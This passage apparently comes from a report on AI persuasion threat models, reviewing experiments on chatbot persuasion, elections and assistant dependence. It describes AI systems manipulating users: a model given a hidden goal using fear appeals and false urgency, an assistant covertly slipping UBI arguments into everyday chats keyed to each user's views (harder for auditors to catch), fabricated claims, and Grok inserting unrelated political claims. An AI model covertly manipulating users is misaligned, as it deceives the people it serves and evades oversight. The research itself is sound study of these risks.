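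Prebunking is meant to avoid the timing problem by warning people in advance. It has helped people recognise manipulation in controlled experiments and some field tests. In a 2022 study by Roozenbeek and colleagues, short videos shown as YouTube advertisements improved viewers' recognition of manipulation techniques by about 5%. The benefit may not last long, however. Orticio and colleagues (2023) cite research by Capewell and colleagues in which the effect was gone after 48 hours unless participants had taken a test immediately after the lesson. Most experiments include such a test, so they may overstate how long the effect lasts for people who only watch a video. Correcting a specific false claim also tends to reduce belief in it more than general training does, but an operator can invent claims faster than anyone can correct them.

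### Chatbots and conspiracy theories

If corrections fail because beliefs are part of people's identity, conspiracy theories should be among the hardest beliefs to change. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and instructed to argue against the belief. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

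Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A drop of that size would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, which is a large change for a short conversation but leaves the person believing more than doubting. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the claims the chatbot used to persuade people and rated 127 true and one misleading.

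Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots persuade people because people trust a machine more than a human opponent. They described the same kind of chatbot to 955 people as either an AI or a human expert. The chatbot reduced unfounded beliefs in both cases, with no significant difference. The arguments therefore seem to matter more than the belief that a neutral machine is making them. Other researchers have tried chatbots on vaccine hesitancy and climate scepticism.

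Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, are less impressed by this line of research. They read the transcripts of the chatbot conversations from Costello and colleagues' research and found a lot of resistance, particularly among the people most invested in their theory. Some thought the chatbot was naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Others objected that it trusted official sources too readily. Wardle and colleagues think survey averages don't show how people form an impression of the chatbot and decide whether to believe it. They also worry that a conversation could strengthen the beliefs of those who resist.

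Unlike belief ratings, transcripts can show how people argue back. But they are poor evidence of backfire, because someone may dispute every point and still end up a little less sure. Some ratings also rise by chance, as in the example with unreliable answers, so Wardle and colleagues would have to show that ratings rose more often among resistant participants than among similar people who had talked about something else. Their complaint that researchers usually measure short-term changes is fair for much of the field but less so for this experiment, which followed up with participants after two months.

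### Persuasion in both directions

Propaganda and corrections both try to change beliefs with words, so anyone who holds the common pessimistic view that only propaganda works needs to explain why corrections don't. If contradicting people generally made them surer of their views, a campaign that contradicted voters' views would strengthen those views too. The backfire effect would therefore protect people from some kinds of AI persuasion, and evidence against the effect is also evidence against that protection.

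A false story may reach people before its correction does, reach more of them, and tell them what they want to hear. But none of these advantages requires people to be immune to evidence, and an honest campaign could have some of them too.

The conspiracy experiments show that a chatbot that answers each of someone's reasons can weaken a belief the person has already volunteered to defend. That is encouraging for fact-checkers, but it is also worrying, because an operator could use the same method on undecided people, who would often be easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues' chatbot had true facts to support its case. A chatbot arguing for a falsehood would have fewer, but it could make some up, and this would do little to weaken its case if the person didn't check.

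## Experiments that measure AI persuasion directly

Researchers can instruct a chatbot to persuade people and measure whether their views change, instead of reasoning from Asch's experiments with lines or studies that used mock articles about Iraq. Several teams have now done this with thousands of people each, so it's fair to ask whether AI threat models still need the older findings at all.

### The standard experiment

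Most of these experiments have the same design. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. They then chat with a language model that the researchers have told to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group talks to a model about something unrelated or has no conversation.

Suppose the statement is that data centres are raising household bills, and both groups average 50 at the start. Afterwards, the people who heard the model's case average 60 and the control group averages 51. The effect is 9 points rather than 10, because answers drift a little even without any attempt at persuasion. The first rating isn't strictly necessary, since random assignment already makes the groups similar, but it makes the estimate more precise by letting researchers compare people who started with the same opinion.

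Even in experiments with a control group, participants can usually tell which way the model is pushing, and some may change their answers to be helpful, as Asch suspected participants did in earlier experiments. Some teams report persuasion in scale points and others report the number of people persuaded per hundred, so their figures can't be compared directly.

### How far a conversation moves people

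*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 10.5 and 6.9. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear gain in persuasion from interaction, but their experiments were far smaller and their conversations shorter.

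Elections are a harder test because many voters already have firm opinions of the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (described in Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to the news service Science in Poland. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on Harris supporters. The team repeated the experiment with more than 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles shortly before their 2025 elections. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the chatbots moved ratings by about 10 points in those countries.

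The American effect may have been smaller because voters had known Trump for years and had little left to learn. A referee in the *Peer Review File, Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* also pointed out that a two-point shift means little if it moves a committed supporter from 100 to 98.

Lin and colleagues' effects were about four times as large as those of traditional political ads in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, but the figures for ads came from other experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models with 19,145 people in two experiments, the first of which compared chatbots with ads directly. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. A video ad of 30 to 60 seconds persuaded 13.5% of people, and the chatbots persuaded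 20.3%.

Chen and colleagues had planned a second comparison, on the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page. They instead used a result from their earlier study, in which the ad had persuaded 9.7 people in a hundred, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' 13.6 is higher than either figure, but the direct evidence comes from one ad on one issue. The chatbots also had more time to make their case, and a typical conversation ran to about 600 words.

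### Against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with highly skilled human persuaders on ten British policy issues. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Many later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations.

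| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in scale points | AI's lead, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

After allowing for chance, no individual human persuader did better than the AI. But everyone had to type, which removed any advantage a canvasser gets from being seen or heard.

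*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), published a year earlier, seems to contradict these results. It combined seven studies and found a difference of just 0.02 SD between AI and human persuaders, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This means that AI and people did about equally well, not that AI failed to persuade anyone.

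The average mostly describes older models used in a less persuasive way. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, so the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, which gave the AI no chance to answer objections. Almost half the participants came from the earlier study by Chen's team, which found no clear difference between a chatbot and human campaign material but did find one when it tested newer models. In the contest with the debaters, the researchers also gave the AI the instruction that had worked best in their previous experiments. Seven studies are too few to show how much each of these changes contributed.

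### Training matters more than size or personal data

Developers make models more capable partly by using more computing power in the first stage of training. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasiveness. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size.

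Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Training two open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. A more effective method used a second model, trained to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an operator wouldn't necessarily need a leading company's model or have to get around its safeguards. The method added only 0.6 points to the leading companies' models.

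Personalisation added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This estimate is much more precise than the one from Hackenburg and Margetts's smaller experiment. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on this information together with nine demographic and political details. None of these methods added more than one point.

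But the 0.43 points measure only the effect of having information about a person before the conversation starts. A model without that information can still adapt to what the person types, so the total effect of adapting to the listener may be larger. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, personalised replies were associated with larger shifts in opinion. One referee objected that this was only a correlation, because the researchers hadn't varied the chatbot's strategies at random.

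### More claims, and more false ones

The 2025 experiments did vary strategies at random. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the plain instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening. Across all conditions, models that made more checkable claims tended to persuade more, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. Lin and colleagues' Canadian results also suggest that facts help persuade, because the effect fell by more than half when the chatbot couldn't use them.

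Chen and colleagues used the same instruction about facts and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 persuaded 11% of people with it and 20% without it. They also suggest that forbidding a model to use facts, as Lin and colleagues did, may make its replies worse in other ways. In Chen and colleagues' own transcripts, citing sources and numbers had no clear relationship with persuasion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone contact a legislator, had the strongest relationship, perhaps because chatbots make them mainly to people who are already being persuaded.

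The contest with the debaters tested quantity more directly. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the number of claims explains much of the AI's advantage, but their own figures suggest that something else matters too. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice that total but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

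Information can persuade people without being correct. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and 78% when they gave it other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of their claims would be inaccurate.

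The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The result doesn't show how persuasive a chatbot would be if it had to invent most of its case.

Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (*r* = .05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. People do much better with headlines in discernment experiments, but there they are asked to judge accuracy and see one headline at a time. The result fits Maynard's hypothesis about fluent chatbots but doesn't confirm it, because nobody compared a chatbot with a human making the same claims.

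### Manipulative tactics don't reliably help

An experiment that measures only persuasion can't show whether a model manipulated anyone, since good arguments change minds too. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore measured manipulative tactics separately from their effects. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in one condition and not to deceive anyone in the other. The control group read cards that also favoured one side.

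In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when they hadn't. Yet the two versions changed people's views about equally well, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other people and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of relationships they tested.

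Manipulation did seem to help in some cases. It strengthened more people's existing views about investments and led more people to switch supplements. So a count of manipulative phrases is a poor guide to how much a model will influence people. The count is still relevant to process harm, which is the harm done by the attempt to manipulate.

The control group also read one-sided arguments, so the study measures the chatbot's advantage over written persuasion, not its total effect. That advantage was largest for investments and smallest for supplements. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the other experiments used British or American participants, so their figures may not apply elsewhere.

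### How long the effects last, and what people do

About a month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, about 34% remained after 41 days. The 2026 team questioned participants again after five to ten months, in a follow-up it hadn't preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Still, a shift that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

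Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could change behaviour as well as opinions by having Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The firm had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

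Akbulut and colleagues' results for behaviour were more mixed. The chatbot made people more willing to sign a petition about a policy and to stake a bonus on their investment plan than the cards did. It had no detectable effect on donations to a campaign group or on spending a bonus on a supplement. In all the tests people risked a few pounds at most, usually money the researchers had just given them, so the results are better evidence about small donations than about savings or votes.

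### Which older claims still matter

These experiments make much of the borrowed psychology unnecessary for a threat model in which a chatbot persuades its own users. Such a threat model can use the measured effects directly, without a general theory of how gullible people are. Participants talked to one partner at a time, so the effects didn't depend on conformity to a majority, and personal data added little to them. The backfire literature isn't needed to judge whether people resist when a chatbot contradicts them, because in the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to the AI.

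But the researchers paid people to take part, whereas a real operator first has to get people into the conversation. The experiments can't show how many voters, or which ones, would spend 14 minutes discussing immigration with a chatbot. Claims about feeds and echo chambers therefore matter as much as before to any threat model that depends on reaching people or keeping them from hearing the other side.

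Payment may also affect how strongly people respond. One of Lin and colleagues' referees suspected that people who agree to chat with an AI are more open to its arguments, and that distraction or cynicism would reduce the effect in a real campaign. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside an experiment, people might be less guarded, or might pay closer attention because they had asked about a real decision. The paid experiments could therefore overstate or understate the effect, and persuasion slipped into chats about other topics needs separate tests.

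The experiments also didn't include an opponent who replied to the chatbot or a fact-checker who corrected it afterwards. Estimating how much of the effect would remain after a correction still requires older research on corrections.

Conversations with a single chatbot provide little evidence about Schroeder and colleagues' swarms, which still depend on social proof. They also provide little evidence about Barnes's AI companion, because although many participants took part several times, none spent months getting attached to the chatbot before it started to argue.

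## From experiments to everyday use and elections

Outside an experiment, a campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, and a company that wants to influence its own users has to steer them to the subject. Until 2026, hardly anyone had measured how often such conversations happen when nobody arranges them.

### Receiving and accepting a message

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, in which people first receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) used this division to estimate what chatbots could do in a real campaign. Reach can matter more than persuasiveness. For example, a chatbot that talks to 1% of voters and changes the minds of 20% of them changes 2 minds per thousand voters. An ad that reaches half of voters and changes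 the minds of 1% of them changes 5 per thousand.

In one survey experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points a month later. A video of a human advocate did about as well. The researchers then ran ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations for $199.74, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If each conversation has the 5-point effect, persuading one person takes 20 conversations and costs $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered that to $53, and recruiting them on Prolific, a site for paid survey-takers, lowered it to $48. The researchers estimated that ordinary video ads cost $100 per voter persuaded.

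The chatbot looks cheaper only because of how the team adjusted the two effects. They assumed that a real-world ad has 1% of the effect it had in the survey, where people had to watch it, but that a chatbot keeps its full effect. The 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. With the median guess of 14%, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would be seven to ten times as expensive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overrated the chatbot. In the same team's 2026 tests, newer chatbots persuaded about 50% more people than a campaign ad did, which isn't nearly enough to close that gap.

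Reaching enough people would also be hard. When the team offered $1, the ad reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed minds. People were probably more willing to respond because a university ran the ads.

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine an invitation from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. On a scale from 1 to 7, average interest was 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain. There was no detectable difference in interest between a human campaigner and a chatbot, but participants found outreach by chatbot less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation behind it. A campaign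 that uses chatbots openly might therefore damage its reputation even among people who never talk to one, a risk that is smaller for an operator who hides behind a fake identity.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience and could instruct the chatbot to slip arguments into ordinary conversations. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a much subtler version of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

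The researchers built their own AI assistant, with web search, voice and image features, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used the assistant for four weeks to get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each participant's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

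The assistant's covert instruction was to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, mention UBI in passing, and add only one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up when someone asks about money or work.

Even so, UBI rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

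Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. The researchers also treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as if it were a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion changed support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the overt conversation changed it by 21 points.

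### Why missed exposure doesn't explain the gap

The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% of people whose assistant never mentioned UBI. Dividing it by 0.60 gives about 0.057 SD for the other 60%. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on the 40%, which is plausible, but the assistant might have influenced some of them by discussing poverty or automation differently. If so, 0.057 SD is too high.

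Some of the mentions were neutral or hedged, so Velez and colleagues counted people as exposed only if their assistant had argued for its assigned side. This gave an estimate of 0.068 SD. If exposure were the whole explanation, the 60% who encountered the subject would have moved by 0.36 SD, and the average for the whole group would have been about 0.22 SD, more than six times the actual result.

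| Estimate | Effect in SD |
|---|---|
| Covert persuasion, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| Adjusted for the share whose assistant mentioned UBI | 0.057 |
| Adjusted for the share whose assistant argued its side | 0.068 |
| Same adjustment, only people with a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One overt conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |

The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. But people who encountered UBI in covert conversations did so in nearly four of them on average, so they read roughly 200 words about it over eight weeks, about as many as the overt group read in one sitting. The number of words therefore doesn't seem to explain much either. It probably matters more that the covert arguments were scattered, often hedged, and irrelevant to what the person had asked.

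Timing also makes the gap look larger. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while many people in the covert group had last read about UBI days or weeks before the survey. As the table shows, the covert effect was larger among people who had recently had a conversation in which UBI could come up. These people weren't a random subset, so the difference might have other causes. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 40% of the effect of an overt conversation remained after a month. If the same happened here, the overt effect would shrink from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD, or four times the covert effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned to measure how both effects faded in a survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

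The researchers also tested whether more exposure had more effect. They used participants' conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but didn't move measurably more. However, the test was too imprecise to rule out an effect of greater exposure. Its confidence interval includes an increase of 0.038 SD for each standard deviation of predicted openings, which is more than the entire average effect.

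An earlier test on the same platform suggests that a covert instruction works better when the user is already discussing the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. For half of them, it followed a covert instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and no longer detectable by nine weeks.

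### What the experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues tested only one issue, and they expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so the assistant may have had more opportunities to influence them than it would have with ordinary users, who could stop at any time.

Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller. A company could mention its subject more than once per conversation, argue harder, or train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. Its users might have trusted the chatbot for years and, unlike the participants, wouldn't have signed a consent form warning them about persuasive information. All participants also answered a question about UBI every week, which may have made them think about it and settle on a view.

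The researchers argue that a more forceful effort would be easier to notice. Even their restrained version made participants slightly more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, by 0.12 to 0.13 SD, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Participants didn't use it less during the experiment, but they were being paid to take part.

Velez and colleagues also suggest that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking a chatbot's replies. That should work if the company gives everyone the same instruction. In the experiment, however, the instruction depended on each person's existing opinion, so an auditor with a new account might not trigger it.

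A chatbot has its best opportunity to influence users when they raise politics themselves, but they seldom ask about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Almost 6% of the conversations involved politics or social issues, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. For a chatbot with tens of millions of users, one in 10,000 is still a large number of people, and those who ask how to vote may be unusually ready to take advice.

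### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Political campaigns have struggled to reach and persuade voters for much longer, and researchers have tested many of them in the field. In 2017 Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Nine new experiments of their own also showed an average effect of zero. Kalla also co-authored both chatbot papers above, so the three papers are not independent sources of doubt.

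The result is harder to dismiss than a laboratory study because canvassers knocked on real voters' doors. But it applies to general elections, where most people already know which party they prefer and hear from both sides. It is weaker evidence about a primary or a referendum on an obscure question. It also measures what one more contact adds to a campaign already in progress, so it doesn't show that voters would behave the same if nobody campaigned.

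Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether repetition helps. In an experiment with two million persuadable voters, they showed 1.7 million of them an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The campaign had small but statistically detectable effects on who voted. If small effects simply added up, 754 ads should have produced a large one. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that an operator can make up for weak messages by sending hundreds of them, at least when the messages are ads.

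A chatbot can answer objections, which an ad can't, and in text-based tests it has outperformed professional canvassers. But door-to-door canvassing is also a conversation, and its average effect on candidate choice is zero. This suggests that a chatbot's advantage in an experiment could mostly disappear by election day too. Nobody has yet run the equivalent field experiment, in which a campaign offers chatbot conversations to randomly chosen voters and researchers measure how those voters vote.

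### Simon and Altay on the 2024 elections

About half the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators predicted that AI would disrupt them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that these predictions greatly overestimated AI's effect, mainly because of how audiences behave. People have limited attention, so producing more content doesn't mean they will see more of it. Those who want false stories can already find plenty. And people judge a video more by who shared it than by how realistic it looks, so AI can make a fake more realistic without making its source more trustworthy.

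They support this with counts from several countries. Fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation in the British election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's elections.

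These counts are good evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would swamp the 2024 campaigns, but weaker evidence about whether AI changed any votes. They miss fakes that nobody recognised, and a single fake can matter if it reaches the right people at the right time. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording went viral in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His side lost, but Simon and Altay point out that distrust and pro-Russian feeling were already widespread, and nobody knows what effect the recording had.

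Simon and Altay also say that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would probably have shown up in polling discrepancies or other anomalies. This is reasonable for a ten-point swing, but polls often miss the result by more than a point, so a one-point swing could decide a close election without leaving a visible sign. They partly concede this, saying that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

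The 2024 elections also can't show what stronger models or different uses would do. In a six-country survey that year, only 5% of people said they had used generative AI to get the latest news. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agrees that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024, but warns that this "should not be mistaken for stability". Simon and Altay wrote that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but that supporting point is already out of date, since chatbots beat both a campaign ad and champion debaters in 2026. Their points about attention and trust have held up better, because a better model doesn't give people more time or make them care more about politics. The experiment with the covert assistant also supports those points.

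### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. By October, the project had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua describes this as disinformation flooding voters' feeds, but the count only measures AI use, and an AI-generated ad isn't necessarily false.

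In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, had won the Senate race in Texas. His victory shows that a candidate can win despite many deepfakes, but not that they had no effect, because nobody knows how many votes he would have won without them. Researchers would have to withhold the ads from randomly chosen places to measure their effect. Republican strategists, whose party had done badly, said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads, so 2026 may also be a poor guide to later elections.

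*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for election information. It also describes research by Jonathan Nagler, which found that people mostly asked for facts, such as the date of the election, and much less often for a judgment about whom to support. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. If each of the 8% in the Pew survey had instead had an equally persuasive conversation, and all the chatbots had argued for the same candidate, the average across all adults would have moved by about 0.3 points.

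But people also read AI answers without going to a chatbot. Xinhua cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about two in five voters had received election information in an AI search summary, twice the share who planned to use AI to research a race. Groups on the left and right now track language models' answers about candidates, and one platform recommends ways to influence those answers. A campaign that succeeded in influencing them wouldn't need to start any conversations, because voters would find its material in answers to their own questions.

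Wrong answers about voting could cause people to lose their vote, even when no campaign is behind the errors. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which AI models answered most questions about when, where and how to vote accurately 92% to 95% of the time, but did worse in Spanish.

Other operators have used existing news outlets to reach readers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI said in October it had detected and stopped. The operators had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated stories for small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, some of which published them. Readers who trusted those outlets would have had little reason to suspect the stories, and the operation did not depend on a chatbot persuading them in conversation.

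Campaigns have also begun to use chatbots to talk to voters. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that these chatbots may give false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. This use most closely resembles the persuasion experiments, and the campaigns' own records could show how many voters reply and how long they keep talking.

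### Assistants that people use every day

An assistant that someone consults every day doesn't have to attract attention, and the user may not think of its advice as persuasion. Threat models about companions and dependence concern this kind of relationship, and election results provide little evidence about it.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version could draw on earlier conversations, another on participants' answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, judged it more competent and became more inclined to take its advice. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close they felt. At first it made them less inclined to take the advice, perhaps because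 they found it unsettling that the chatbot already seemed to know them.

After the five days, people who had used the version with memory or the one without personal information were less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot knew their questionnaire answers showed no decline with friends and experts. If the decline is real and continues, it would matter to a threat model about dependence, because friends and experts are most likely to notice that an assistant is giving bad or slanted advice. But all three groups talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the decline came from the chatbot, from thinking about relationships or from answering the same questions repeatedly. Five days is also a very short time in a relationship.

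Akbulut and colleagues summarise several related studies. In one by Kirk and colleagues, chatbots that behaved as if they wanted a relationship had some effect on users' attachment. Personalisation made people see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool, but had no detectable effect on their social and emotional health. Luettgau and colleagues found that after a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot, people reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships. In a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues, repeated exposure to a flattering AI affected users' satisfaction with their social lives. These studies suggest that people act on an assistant's advice in matters where a mistake could harm them, but they don't show that an assistant can change someone's politics.

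Barnes's companion scenario assumed that partners strongly influence each other's opinions. Simon and Altay review research suggesting that couples mostly agree because people choose partners who already share their views, and that partners' views converge only modestly afterwards. This research weakens the premise for an average user. Its implications are less clear for a companion that a company has designed to persuade, since few people choose a partner who regularly tries to change their politics.

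Dependence may also affect only a few people, in which case it could easily go unnoticed in the average result of the covert experiment. If 3% of users trusted an assistant so much that it moved their views by one standard deviation (SD), and nobody else moved, the average effect would be 0.03 SD, almost exactly what Velez and colleagues found. There is no sign that this happened. People who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. To find such a group, researchers would have to recruit people who already rely heavily on an assistant and follow them for much longer than eight weeks.

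## How far to trust a finding before and after replication

Researchers have repeated Asch's line experiment and the backfire experiments often enough to show which one held up. Most experiments on AI persuasion are too recent or too expensive for anyone to have repeated them closely. Until someone does, anyone using one in a threat model can get a rough idea of how much to trust it from how often older findings held up when researchers retested them.

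### SCORE and earlier replication projects

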